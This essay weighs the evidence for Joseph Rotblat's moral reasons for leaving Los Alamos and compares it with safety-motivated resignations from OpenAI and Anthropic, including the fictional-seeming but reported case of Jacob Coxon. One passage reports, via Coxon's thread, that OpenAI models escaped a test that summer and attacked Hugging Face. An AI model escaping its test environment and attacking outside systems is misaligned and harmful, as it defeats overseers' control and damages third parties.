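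His accounts of Groves's remark are less consistent. They differ on whether subduing the Soviets was the bomb's real purpose or one of several. The difference matters because having several purposes could reflect ordinary military planning, whereas a different real purpose would mean Groves had let the scientists work under a false impression. Groves testified under oath in 1954, at Oppenheimer's security clearance hearing, that within about two weeks of taking charge he had regarded Russia as the enemy and had run the project on that basis. Yet in his April 1945 report for Truman, he wrote that the target had always been Japan. He may have described the bomb's purpose differently to different people.

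Groves had the opportunity to make the remark. His biographer Stan Norris used Groves's records to show that he was at Los Alamos on 1–3 March and 25–29 March 1944, and thought Groves more likely made the remark on the later visit. Norris was commenting on *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, an article by Alex Wellerstein (2012), a historian of nuclear secrecy. Wellerstein found the remark believable but a little "too perfect". Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, suggested that Groves might have been testing the loyalty of a foreigner he had only just admitted. If so, the remark is weak evidence of the project's purpose. The historian Barton Bernstein, who had questioned the accuracy of Rotblat's memory, replied to Brown that the idea "cannot be dismissed", though he was not ready to adopt it. Groves probably said something of the kind, but the exact wording is too uncertain to support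 strong conclusions.

Norris also pointed out that Rotblat stayed for another eight months after Groves's remark. This is hard to reconcile with popular versions of the story in which Rotblat leaves because of the remark, but much easier to reconcile with his own account. He had joined to deter a German bomb, and that reason held as long as Germany might have one, whatever Groves had in mind for the Russians. If he had left in April 1944, it would have been harder to believe that deterrence had kept him there. In his emails, he said plainly that the remark had shocked him but had not made him leave.

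The date of the German news is harder to settle. When Sherwin objected that October was too early, because the Alsos mission had not yet found its evidence, Rotblat insisted on the date and said that intelligence had known something earlier. This is possible, since Chadwick had confided in him before about mysterious German construction on the Channel coast. Intelligence officers feared that it was for firing radioactive material at London, and Rotblat calculated that the Germans couldn't make enough of the material. The piece in *The New York Review of Books*, however, traced Chadwick's news to the papers that Alsos found at Strasbourg in late November. According to Norris, Groves was convinced only around the beginning of December, and tried to limit how many scientists heard the news so that they would keep working.

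Rotblat's confidence about dates is weak evidence by itself. He told Sherwin that he had reached Los Alamos in January 1944, but according to Groves's appointment book he was in Groves's Washington office at 8:30 on the morning of 25 February, before he travelled on to New Mexico. Still, October fits the later events better. If Chadwick's news came from Strasbourg, Rotblat had less than a month to ask for his release, rebut the spy file, attend his farewell party, spend a few days in Washington and catch his ship, which would have been possible but difficult. If the news came in October, it was an early indication rather than proof, and he acted on it anyway. That would suggest that he had already been looking for a reason to go.

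The lost box is the most doubtful detail in Rotblat's essay. He wrote that it contained all his documents, yet his archive, now at Churchill College, Cambridge, includes many of his personal papers from Los Alamos. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that papers in the archive are inconsistent with some aspects of his account, and considers how that could have happened. He may have carried some papers separately and forgotten it. Whatever the explanation, a vivid detail in the essay can be wrong, so the vividness of the dinner with Groves isn't evidence that Rotblat described it accurately.

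### Family, nationality and a job at Liverpool

According to Wellerstein, who heard Brown speak in 2012, Rotblat warned readers when he first told the story of his departure that he had left out personal elements, and that "their exclusion does not mean that they are unimportant". Brown thought these elements were very important.

Rotblat's most obvious personal reason for leaving was his wife, Tola. She had last written to him in December 1939, and he had heard nothing from his family since. Worry about her made a good cover story because it was true, as he admitted to Sherwin. He could search for her more easily from Britain, which was closer to Poland, than from a laboratory in New Mexico where censors read the mail. He had gone to Los Alamos even though she had already been missing for four years, but by the end of 1944 the Soviet army had reached Poland, so there was now some prospect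 of finding her. A man with no views about the bomb might well have left at that point. In March 1945 his brother-in-law wrote to tell him that the Germans had murdered her.

Brown also believed, according to Wellerstein, that the project had pushed Rotblat out because of a quarrel over French scientists. Isegoria's *France acquired a bargaining power out of all proportion* (2025) reprints Groves's side of the quarrel. A French group under Frédéric Joliot had patented ways of controlling the energy of uranium in 1939 and assigned the patents to a French government agency. After the Allies liberated Paris, some of Joliot's former assistants, who were working on the project in Canada, wanted to go home and see Joliot, by then a known Communist. Groves was alarmed that they might take secrets with them, and he blamed the British. Chadwick therefore had an interest in removing everyone who wasn't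 British from his mission, and Rotblat was still a Polish citizen who planned to return to Poland.

This could explain why nobody tried very hard to keep him, but it has weaknesses as an explanation of why he left. Wellerstein dates the quarrel to December 1944. If Rotblat asked to leave in October, the quarrel can't have prompted his request, though it may have helped him get permission. If he asked in December, Chadwick could have raised the subject first. Rotblat says Chadwick objected to his going, which is the opposite of what we would expect if Brown were right, but Rotblat is the only witness to that conversation. Naturalisation was another remedy open to Chadwick. Underwood's (2011) slides for a talk on Rotblat's return to Liverpool list it among the subjects of a letter Chadwick sent Rotblat in April 1945, along with his possible return to Poland and the danger that his brother-in-law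 might cause him.

Rotblat also had a job waiting at Liverpool. *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (Brown, 2025) quotes letters in which Chadwick saw "very obvious advantages" in having him back and wrote that he knew more about the cyclotron than anyone then in England. Chadwick wanted Rotblat to revive the department and organise the data on nuclear physics that British scientists were bringing home from America. By February 1945 Rotblat was writing a memorandum on nuclear research and planning cyclotrons for Liverpool and Cambridge.

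Brown's 2025 article doesn't repeat the argument about the French. It describes the circumstances of Rotblat's departure as far more complicated than the essay's "moralistic account", "but no less noble".

Rotblat's motive is harder to infer because he had other reasons to leave. His wife was missing, his country needed rebuilding and he had a post in Liverpool, so he might well have left even if he had still thought the work justified. Nobody else at Los Alamos was in the same position, so there is nobody to compare him with.

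The behaviour of Rotblat's colleagues suggests that he had mixed motives. Many of them had also joined out of fear of a German bomb, but they stayed when that fear ended, so something else must have distinguished him. He told Sherwin that it was his sense of having started the British research himself. It may equally have been that he had somewhere to go and someone to look for. These explanations could both be true. Most likely, he had become unhappy with the work, heard that Germany was no longer a threat, and had fewer reasons than his friends to stay.

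The evidence that Rotblat left for moral reasons therefore comes less from the departure itself than from what he said about it. His consistency supports his account, since he named the same deciding reason every time, and that reason fits a rationale other refugees had written down in 1940. De Silva also told him to keep the reason quiet. If Rotblat had asked to leave only because of his wife, de Silva would have had nothing to suppress and Chadwick would have needed no cover story. But Rotblat is also the main source for de Silva's instruction. A note from the time by Chadwick or de Silva, recording what Rotblat had said, would be stronger evidence than all the interviews together.

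### Was he the only one?

Writers often call Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project. Marnham, in *Shadow of the Bomb*, describes him as the only one who left Los Alamos, which is wrong because Edward Condon had left in 1943. The museum makes the narrower claim that he was the only one to leave the project for moral reasons. *The New York Review of Books* adds the qualifier "as far as I know".

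No other scientist who left on moral grounds appears in these accounts, but that is weaker evidence than it seems that Rotblat was the only one. His own reason stayed out of the public record for four decades. Anyone who had counted moral departures in 1950, using the reasons people gave when they left, would have found none, because Rotblat would have seemed to have left out of worry for his wife. Thousands of people worked on the project, and the same secrecy applied to anyone else who left it for moral reasons. It is safer to call him the only scientist *known* to have done so, and even that depends on his account of his motives, since family and nationality may also have mattered.

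### What the exit cost and what it meant

Rotblat gave up little in material terms. He left the most advanced physics laboratory in the world during a war and risked annoying Chadwick, his patron and friend, but he got a senior position in his own field, in a department that wanted him. An employee who gives up a fortune by quitting today may lose far more.

The spy file was much more serious, because a foreigner suspected of passing atomic secrets to Moscow in 1944 could have gone to prison or worse. But Rotblat learned of the file only after asking to leave, so it isn't evidence of how much he was prepared to risk when he asked. Once he knew that security officers regarded his wish to go home as a sign of treason, he could have withdrawn the request to calm them down, but he went ahead with it.

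Rotblat's departure couldn't warn or persuade anybody, because hardly anyone knew why he was leaving. Chadwick and de Silva knew the reason, but neither approved of it. The colleagues at his farewell party were told that he was leaving because of his missing wife, so his departure gave them no evidence of what he thought about the bomb. The public didn't know that the project existed.

Rotblat left because he thought the justification for his work had lapsed, which is a narrower belief than people tend to assume and didn't require him to think the bomb any more dangerous than before. He had thought since 1939 that an atomic bomb would be terribly destructive, and that was why he wanted Britain to have one before Hitler could use his. In 1944 he came to believe that Germany would not build one. Talks with Bohr had also made him more worried about the years after the war, but he kept working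 for months after they began.

Rotblat regretted the bomb, but he didn't claim to have concluded in 1944 that nobody should ever build one. He wrote in 1985 that, "not being an absolute pacifist", he could not guarantee that he would act differently if a similar situation arose.

### Medicine and Pugwash

He came closer to that view after Hiroshima. Brown writes that the news deepened his despair over Tola, and that he resolved to campaign against nuclear weapons and to leave nuclear physics for medicine. He gave public lectures calling for a three-year halt to atomic research. He also stopped believing in the deterrence argument that had brought him into the work. Underwood (2009), in *Joseph Rotblat*, explains that he now thought Hitler would have used the bomb whatever the consequences. In 1946 Rotblat helped to found the Atomic Scientists' Association, and then started the Atom Train,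 an exhibition on nuclear energy that toured Britain in 1947 and 1948, according to the Churchill Archives Centre's *The Papers of Professor Sir Joseph Rotblat*.

Rotblat took longer to give up nuclear physics. He ran the Liverpool department until Chadwick returned, then won a large government grant for a more powerful accelerator and chose a site for it in the crypt of an unbuilt cathedral. Brown pointed out in his 2012 talk that Rotblat also spent several years teaching nuclear physics to people he knew would work on Britain's own atomic programme. This is easier to explain if he left Los Alamos because he objected to making a particular bomb he no longer saw a need for than if he believed no scientist should contribute to such weapons in any way. Teaching is a step removed from weapons work, and most people in his place would have found it easy to see teaching as harmless.

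His move to medicine is better evidence of conviction than his departure from Los Alamos. In 1949 he applied for the chair of physics at the medical college of St Bartholomew's Hospital in London, and Chadwick tried hard to keep him. As Rotblat told Brown in 1994, Chadwick's last argument was that Rotblat was close to election to the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, but would never get in if he took the job. Rotblat took it anyway, and the Royal Society did not elect him until 1995, when he was 86, after Peierls heard the story and took up his case. This time he knew what he might lose before he decided, and an ambitious nuclear physicist would have been reluctant to give it up. Here too he may have had other motives, since the post was a professorship in the capital and he had already begun using radioactive materials to treat patients at Liverpool. The choice is also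 stronger evidence of what he wanted to do with his own skills than of how dangerous he thought nuclear weapons were.

In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Rotblat (1998) gave its yield as 15 megatons, a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Fallout covered a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew later died. Rotblat went on BBC television to explain how the hydrogen bomb differed from earlier weapons. A few months later a Japanese scientist gave him an analysis of the dust from the boat. Rotblat used it to work out that most of the explosive energy came from fission, and that he had greatly understated the bomb's power on television. He made his report public despite official opposition, just as the British Cabinet was secretly deciding to develop its own hydrogen bomb.

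The broadcast had impressed the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who also took part, and he and Rotblat became friends. In 1955 Rotblat signed the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, a warning about the hydrogen bomb. It led to the first Pugwash conference, in 1957, which brought scientists from both sides of the Cold War to a village in Nova Scotia to discuss nuclear weapons. Rotblat was secretary-general of the Pugwash organisation until 1973 and stayed active in it for the rest of his life. He and the organisation shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Nobody could have counted on that reward in the 1950s, when his campaigning made the government suspicious of him and gave him a reputation as a left-winger at a conservative hospital.

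Rotblat's forty years of unpaid campaigning are strong evidence that he sincerely feared nuclear weapons after 1945, but weaker evidence of why he left Los Alamos in December 1944. By the time he began to campaign, the Americans had destroyed two cities and he had learned of his wife's death, and either could have changed him. He might have become the same campaigner even if he had left only to look for his family. At the Pugwash conferences, he met former Manhattan Project colleagues who had stayed to finish the bomb but now shared his fears.

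## Resignations from AI companies

Joseph Rotblat waited forty years to publish his reason for leaving Los Alamos. People who quit AI companies over the dangers of the work usually explain why on the social network X, often the day they leave, so nobody has to rely on what they remember decades later. But they may want the attention, and their pay is complicated, so outsiders can easily misjudge what they gave up.

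### The first departures, 2020 to 2024

Dario Amodei, who ran research at OpenAI, left in December 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021. Anthropic has always presented itself as more safety-minded than OpenAI, as Huamani notes in *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). The founders kept building the same technology, so they evidently distrusted OpenAI's approach more than the work itself.

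Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in May 2023. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, he wanted to speak freely about the risks and put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent. At 75, he also had an ordinary reason to retire. His complaint was about the technology rather than Google, which he said had acted responsibly.

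Jan Leike co-led the OpenAI team that studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that OpenAI's "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic the same month.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, had left in April. He said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He later became executive director of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. His departure attracted little notice until OpenAI's terms for departing employees became public.

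### The price of leaving

AI companies pay researchers partly in shares, or in rights that work much like shares, and these usually vest in instalments over about four years. Often nothing vests before a first date, known as the cliff, so someone who leaves earlier gets no shares. At Anthropic the cliff comes after six months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

Suppose a company grants a researcher $4 million in shares, which vest monthly over four years with a six-month cliff.

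| Leaves after | Keeps | Forfeits | Two more months would have added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | nothing | $4 million | $500,000 |
| 6 months | $500,000 | $3.5 million | $167,000 |
| 24 months | $2 million | $2 million | $167,000 |
| 42 months | $3.5 million | $500,000 | $167,000 |

Newspapers tend to report the amount forfeited, which overstates the sacrifice because the researcher would have had to work for years to earn those shares and can earn money elsewhere in that time. The last column is a better measure of what someone loses by leaving now rather than a little later. That loss is greatest just before the vesting cliff.

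Vested shares in a private company are also hard to sell because they have no public market. Employees mostly wait for a tender offer, in which the company arranges for investors to buy shares from its staff. If the company can exclude former employees from these sales, someone who quits may own shares worth millions on paper but be unable to sell them.

OpenAI also used to ask departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a contract in which they promised never to criticise the company or tell anyone that they had made this promise. Anyone who refused risked losing shares that had already vested. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed the practice in May 2024.

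Kokotajlo refused, expecting to lose shares that he later valued at about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. After Piper's report, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that the clause should never have been in its documents. Within days OpenAI dropped the clause and released most former employees from their promises. In June it said former staff could sell shares in tender offers on the same terms as current staff.

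Kokotajlo therefore kept his shares, but this doesn't weaken the evidence, which depends on what he thought he would lose when he decided. In the earlier model of leaving, vesting cut the amount an employee stood to lose from 2 to 0.4, and at that level believers and non-believers both left. OpenAI's contract put the other 1.6 back at stake, but only for people who wanted to remain free to criticise the company. Someone who only wanted another job would have signed. His refusal to sign is much better evidence of sincerity than his resignation, and probably the best from any of these departures. But it doesn't show what he was sincere about, since someone who objected to gagging clauses on principle might also have refused.

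The contract also makes it hard to tell whether people who left OpenAI before May 2024 stayed silent because they had no complaint or because they had signed it. If more former employees have spoken out since then, one reason may be that doing so no longer puts their savings at risk.

Planned share listings also affect the decision to resign. Anthropic filed confidentially in June 2026 to list its shares and was reportedly aiming for mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, while OpenAI hopes to list at more than $1 trillion, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Anthropic did not begin its roadshow, the investor presentations that precede a listing, until 19 November (Willison, 2026).

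Before an AI company goes public, its employees have an extra reason to stay and to avoid saying anything that might lower the share price. Afterwards they can sell their vested shares, usually following a wait of some months, and many will be rich enough to leave for any reason, so a wave of resignations at that point would be weak evidence that staff were alarmed about the work.

### Adler, Sharma and Hitzig

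Steven Adler announced on 27 January 2025 that he had left OpenAI the previous November, after four years working on safety there. He wrote that he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development", and that the industry's race to build human-level AI was a very risky gamble because no company knew how to make such systems reliably do what people want. He has since written about AI safety independently. A typical first grant of shares vests in full over four years, so he probably gave up little besides future pay.

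Two more researchers resigned in the same week of February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who had led the safeguards research team at Anthropic, posted a letter on X saying that "the world is in peril". He mentioned bioweapons and the state of the wider world as well as AI. NDTV's *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'* reports that he cited a conflict of values, but he didn't accuse Anthropic of anything specific. He planned to write, study poetry and move back to Britain to "become invisible".

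The economist Zoë Hitzig resigned after two years at OpenAI because it decided to put advertising in ChatGPT. She explained her decision in an essay for *The New York Times*. She feared that a company dependent on advertising would come under pressure to exploit what people tell the chatbot about their health, relationships and beliefs, though she didn't think advertising was wrong in itself.

Her departure is easier to interpret than Sharma's. She left as OpenAI began testing the advertisements, and a researcher who was merely tired or bored would have had no reason to leave that week. Sharma's letter followed the release of a new Anthropic model, but he didn't say the model was why he left. He gave up a senior post for poetry, so he was surely sincere about something, but readers have had to guess what he thought Anthropic was doing wrong, if anything.

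### Jacob Coxon

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a much more junior researcher, drew more attention than all of these people together when he resigned from Anthropic with a thread of seven posts on X. Coxon was 27, came from Britain and had studied mathematics. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns by predicting vast amounts of text.

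Coxon resigned and posted about it on Tuesday 8 September, when it was already Wednesday in Britain, but reports disagree on the date. Nolan's article puts the announcement on a Monday, which would have been 7 September. Huamani, writing for the Associated Press, gives Tuesday, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) gives "late Tuesday". Coxon wrote "I resigned from Anthropic today" in his thread. The environmental journalist Andy Revkin copied the thread into *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (2026), a newsletter timestamped 10.39 p.m. on the Tuesday in New York, and described it as posted "this evening".

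He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that can improve itself and is far more capable than people. At OpenAI, he wrote, many people "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He wrote that people at Anthropic did understand the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He thought nobody should launch such a gamble "from a private company's Slack", a workplace messaging service.

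He also wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives admit this more readily in private than to the press. He was hopeful about agreements between American companies to slow down. He thought such agreements had become more realistic since OpenAI's models escaped from a test that summer and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He added that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable. He ended by asking other researchers whether they should keep their heads down or "call for different conditions".

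Forlini (2026), a reporter at *Fortune*, objected that he had not said what anyone should do about it. That is a little harsh, because he had named two measures, but he spent only a sentence on each.

The next day he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep ahead of its competitors. He expected the pressure to race to make it cut corners eventually. In Anthropic's case, his charge of irresponsibility is therefore a judgement on its decision to race at all, not a report of misconduct. According to Gizmodo, he acknowledged that he wasn't revealing any secret about what the industry's leaders believe.

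He was well placed to report what his colleagues said to each other, and several who stayed at Anthropic publicly confirmed that part of his account. He also had a good view of how quickly models were improving, but no special expertise in whether anyone could control them. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) described him as a former safety researcher, and *Fortune*'s headline on Huamani's report credited him with three years at Anthropic alone. Both errors make him look better qualified to judge Anthropic's safety work than he was.

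#### What he gave up

Coxon says he worked at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested. The software blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, repeats a report that Coxon joined only in July and mentions critics who say he lasted six weeks. He can't have started in July and stayed four months, so at least one of these accounts is wrong. In every account, though, he left before any of his Anthropic shares vested.

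The size of his grant isn't public, but the timing of his resignation is still evidence about his motives. If he had wanted only to move on, or to become famous, he could have waited until November and left with the shares. Axios contrasts him with researchers, particularly from Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and had presumably collected their stock. The main weakness of this evidence is that people who dislike a new job often leave within months, whatever they think of its dangers.

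Coxon said that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He was responding to a common suspicion that warnings about all-powerful AI are advertising for the companies that make it. But he still owns shares in OpenAI, so he stands to benefit if frightening people about AI raises the value of AI companies. However, he also accused OpenAI of irresponsibility shortly before it hoped to go public, and suggested that governments might have to ban the improvements its valuation depends on, so he was probably not trying to promote his shares.

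#### Reach and response

The first post had 115 million views by Wednesday and 169 million by Sunday. Leike's in 2024 got 6.1 million and Sharma's about 1 million. (Views include people who scroll past a post or see it twice, so Huamani's statement that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight is probably too high.)

Coxon drew a large audience even though more senior people had said the same thing before. Paddo credits the colleagues who agreed with Coxon. Lichtenberg thinks the public was readier to listen because so many Americans had turned against data centres that year. In one poll, 64 per cent opposed building them rapidly. He also describes how opinions can spread in a cascade, with each person treating the number of people who already hold a view as a reason to adopt it. A cascade can spread false warnings as well as true ones, so 169 million views are no better evidence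 than 1 million that the warning is accurate.

Politicians responded within two days. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator whose committee oversees the US Commerce Department, called the risk "scary as hell" and said he was working on a bill with the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and a Democrat, Amy Klobuchar. Another Republican, Representative Anna Paulina Luna, asked for a special session on AI. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty.

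Reuters judged this reaction broader than the reaction to earlier warnings from AI company staff, though most of those calling for new rules were Democrats (*‘AI could kill all humans’*, BNN Bloomberg, 2026). Coxon seems to have given politicians an occasion to speak about AI, but some of them were already working on legislation. Thune had told Reuters in July that he had been working on his "for quite a while", and Sanders was already drafting his. The midterm elections were also two months away.

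Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI commented at first. Anthropic then told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, while OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets, according to paddo. On Wednesday OpenAI said it was pressing for mandatory national safety rules because it was concerned that AI could speed up its own development.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, published an essay on slowing AI development. In PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026), he argues that an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." They still differed on what to do. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", whereas Coxon had raised the possibility of a ban. Paddo concludes that Amodei gave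 up nothing by agreeing.

About three weeks later, on 5 October, Coxon was due to testify before the New York City Council, along with Kokotajlo and representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that one proposal before the council would give whistleblowers who report violations by AI companies a share of the resulting fines. The proposal might bring out useful information. It would also give future whistleblowers a financial motive, which Coxon didn't have when he resigned.

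### David Robinson

David Robinson left OpenAI in late September 2026 after three and a half years and published his reasons in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. By his own account, he led the writing of the safety reports that accompany the company's major launches. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) puts the number of reports at twelve. *OpenAI安全系统团队负责人辞职* (2026), from the Chinese business news service Yicai, goes further and describes him as head of the safety systems team, adding that he used to run the company's policy planning.

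Robinson criticised OpenAI's practice of releasing products, looking for problems and then fixing them. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work with the rigour of a nuclear power station. OpenAI replied that it continued to strengthen its safety measures.

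He was criticising a process that he had spent years describing to the public, and readers could fairly ask why he had put up with it for so long. But few people could have known it better. His opinion on whether OpenAI is careful deserves more weight than Coxon's, although only a tiny fraction of Coxon's audience can have read it.

He probably gave up a smaller share of what he had been promised than Coxon did. If his first grant vested over four years, seven-eighths of it was already his, and OpenAI had long since stopped threatening to take back vested shares. Later grants could change that estimate considerably.

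Not long before, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, saying that they had mishandled sensitive material and that it was not punishing them for raising safety concerns. TechCrunch, the technology news site that Bot Mutiny relied on, reported no connection with Robinson. The three did not choose to leave, so their dismissals are not evidence of what they believed, but the dismissals may have made other employees more nervous about objecting.

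### Why a count of departures proves little

Lichtenberg counted at least five notable "safety-motivated" exits or mass statements since 2023, including Coxon's. One of the five is the open letter of July 2026, whose signatories kept their jobs. Another is the resignation of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, in May 2024. He had clashed with Altman, but his farewell message expressed confidence that OpenAI would build safe AI, and a month later he announced his own company. The other three did not all involve the same complaint.

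| Person | Left | Main complaint | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | OpenAI, 2020–21 | OpenAI's approach to safety | Founded a rival |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Google, May 2023 | The technology, with no complaint about Google | Gave public warnings |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, April 2024 | OpenAI would not act responsibly | Ran a forecasting group |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Products came before safety | Joined Anthropic |
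| Steven Adler | OpenAI, November 2024 | The whole industry's race | Wrote independently |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | A world in peril, with no specific accusation | Planned to study poetry |
| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI, February 2026 | Advertising in ChatGPT | Published an essay |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Racing to superintelligence | Said he was leaving the industry |
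| David Robinson | OpenAI, September 2026 | A culture of trial and error | Published an essay |

Hitzig's resignation, and probably Sharma's, can't be counted as evidence that insiders expect extinction. Robinson's argument would hold even if the worst AI could do was break into other companies' computers. The resignations support a vaguer claim quite well, that people with inside knowledge of these companies have repeatedly been unhappy with how the companies balance safety against speed. But they're a poor sample even for that, because journalists notice people who denounce their employer and rarely report on those who leave contented.

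Ordinary turnover accounts for far more departures. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that about 80 per cent of Anthropic's recruits and about 67 per cent of OpenAI's were still there after two years. At OpenAI's rate, 330 of every 1,000 recruits would leave within two years, whereas the table lists five people who left the company over two and a half years. Most of the others presumably left for better jobs or personal reasons, though some may have shared the same fears and said nothing. The companies don't publish how often safety researchers leave compared with other researchers of similar age and pay, which would be a more useful figure.

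### Other reasons to leave

Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI, so his departure may have been a career move as well as a protest. Anthropic was an obvious choice both for someone who thought OpenAI neglected safety and for someone who only wanted a similar job with more support. Leike evidently didn't think it wrong to work for a company that builds frontier models. Coxon didn't go to a competitor, so a career move doesn't explain his resignation as long as he stays out of the industry.

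Burnout is hardest to rule out in Sharma's case. His wish to read poetry somewhere quiet could reflect exhaustion or fear, and years of worrying about bioweapons could have caused both. His plan to disappear makes it unlikely that he was seeking fame.

Coxon clearly wanted publicity. *The Wall Street Journal* published an interview with him 18 minutes before his thread appeared, and three accounts that follow AI policy shared it within 15 minutes. Within a week he had been on national television. Paddo compares the arrangement to an ordinary press embargo, which seems right. A person who believes everyone is in danger has good reason to tell as many people as possible, so the preparation doesn't distinguish a believer from someone who wants to be famous.

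We also shouldn't judge Coxon by an audience he couldn't have foreseen. Before September 2026 the best precedents were Leike and Sharma, who got a few million views at most and were both far more senior. If Coxon hoped for a similar reception, he expected much less attention than he got. The next person to resign will know about the 169 million views, so the same act will be somewhat weaker evidence of belief.

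Former insiders can also now make a career out of criticising the industry. Kokotajlo runs an organisation that forecasts AI's effects, and Adler writes about its risks. Few people would have planned on such a career in early 2024, when Kokotajlo put most of his family's money at risk to keep the right to speak. Later resigners can weigh that prospect against the shares they lose.

### Compared with Rotblat

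Rotblat gave up less money than most of these people. He went to a senior post at Liverpool, whereas Coxon gave up shares in one of the most valuable companies in the world and Kokotajlo risked $1.7 million. But Rotblat was accused of spying for Stalin in a security file that could have put him in prison, and none of the AI researchers faced such an accusation. Employers in their field also compete fiercely for staff, so most could earn a good living again, though perhaps not at the company they had denounced.

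The two sets of departures differ most in how public they were. Rotblat had no audience to impress, but his account of his motives comes from decades later, which makes it weaker evidence of what he was thinking at the time. Coxon's words date from the day he resigned, but because millions of strangers could applaud them, it is harder to tell whether he would have acted without an audience. The evidence for Kokotajlo's motives in refusing to sign suffers less from both problems, because he refused in private, expected to lose most of his family's wealth, and explained his decision within weeks.

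Their reasons for leaving also differed. Rotblat had joined because he feared that Germany would build the bomb first, and he left when he heard that it wouldn't. Coxon left while the race was still going on, because he objected to racing. He said Anthropic's staff believe they must build the technology before someone less responsible does, which is close to the belief that led Rotblat to start work on the bomb in 1939. OpenAI, Google and the Chinese companies are still developing AI, so a researcher at Anthropic who reasoned as Rotblat did would still be working there.

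## Those who refused to join and those who stayed

Joseph Rotblat left the bomb project, but a few physicists had refused to join it, and some of his colleagues at Los Alamos shared his doubts and stayed. There is little evidence that the refusers saw the danger most clearly, or that those who stayed never really believed in the danger.

### Four physicists who said no

Lise Meitner worked with Otto Hahn in Berlin until 1938, when she fled to Sweden. During the war the British asked her to join the physicists they were sending to the Manhattan Project, and she declined. *In Praise of Those Who Would Not Build the Bomb* (Watkins, 2011) quotes her answer as "I will have nothing to do with a bomb", citing a biography by Ruth Lewin Sime. Sime attributed the refusal to deep revulsion. As an X-ray technician in the First World War, Meitner had seen what weapons do to people. She had something to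 gain by accepting, though, because she faced prejudice as a woman scientist in Sweden.

Max Born, a founder of quantum mechanics and another refugee from Hitler, taught in Edinburgh. He wanted the Nazi regime destroyed, by force if necessary, but thought it "absurd and detestable" to do it by killing ordinary people in their homes. He turned down efforts to recruit him to the British project and advised his colleague Klaus Fuchs to do the same, but Fuchs joined and passed the project's secrets to the Soviet Union. Born explained his reasons in the past tense, so he apparently wrote them down after the war, when refusing was much easier to defend.

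Franco Rasetti had been Enrico Fermi's closest collaborator in Rome, and by 1942 he was teaching at Laval University in Quebec. That September, according to uniaktuell's *A nuclear explosion in the soul*, recruiters in Montreal offered him a prominent, well-paid post on a secret project. He replied, "My answer is NO and it is final!" The article gives no source for these words. Ouellet (2023), in *Franco Rasetti*, says the offer came from the Anglo-Canadian project. Rasetti told an Italian newspaper in 1968 that he would have refused the Manhattan Project too if it had asked him, which implies that it never did.

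The best document for any of the four is a letter Rasetti wrote to his friend the physicist Enrico Persico in April 1946. He was so disgusted by the latest uses of physics that he was thinking of giving it up for geology and biology, and he thanked God that he had managed to have nothing to do with them. He wrote the letter eight months after Hiroshima and it doesn't mention the offer, so the editors of the Italian edition of Ouellet's book go too far in thinking it shows irrefutably why he refused. Much of his complaint is that physics had lost its free and international character and become a tool of political and military oppression.

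Rasetti's temperament also made refusing easy. He had collected insects since childhood, and he told the newspaper that he couldn't stand the haste and competition of modern research. In 1958 he turned down the directorship of a civilian laboratory for Euratom, the European atomic energy agency, without hesitation, mainly because he didn't like organising things or the politics involved. He might therefore have refused to join a large wartime laboratory even if he had no moral objection to its work. But as an Italian in Canada in 1942, he was officially an enemy alien, which made it a bad time to turn down war work.

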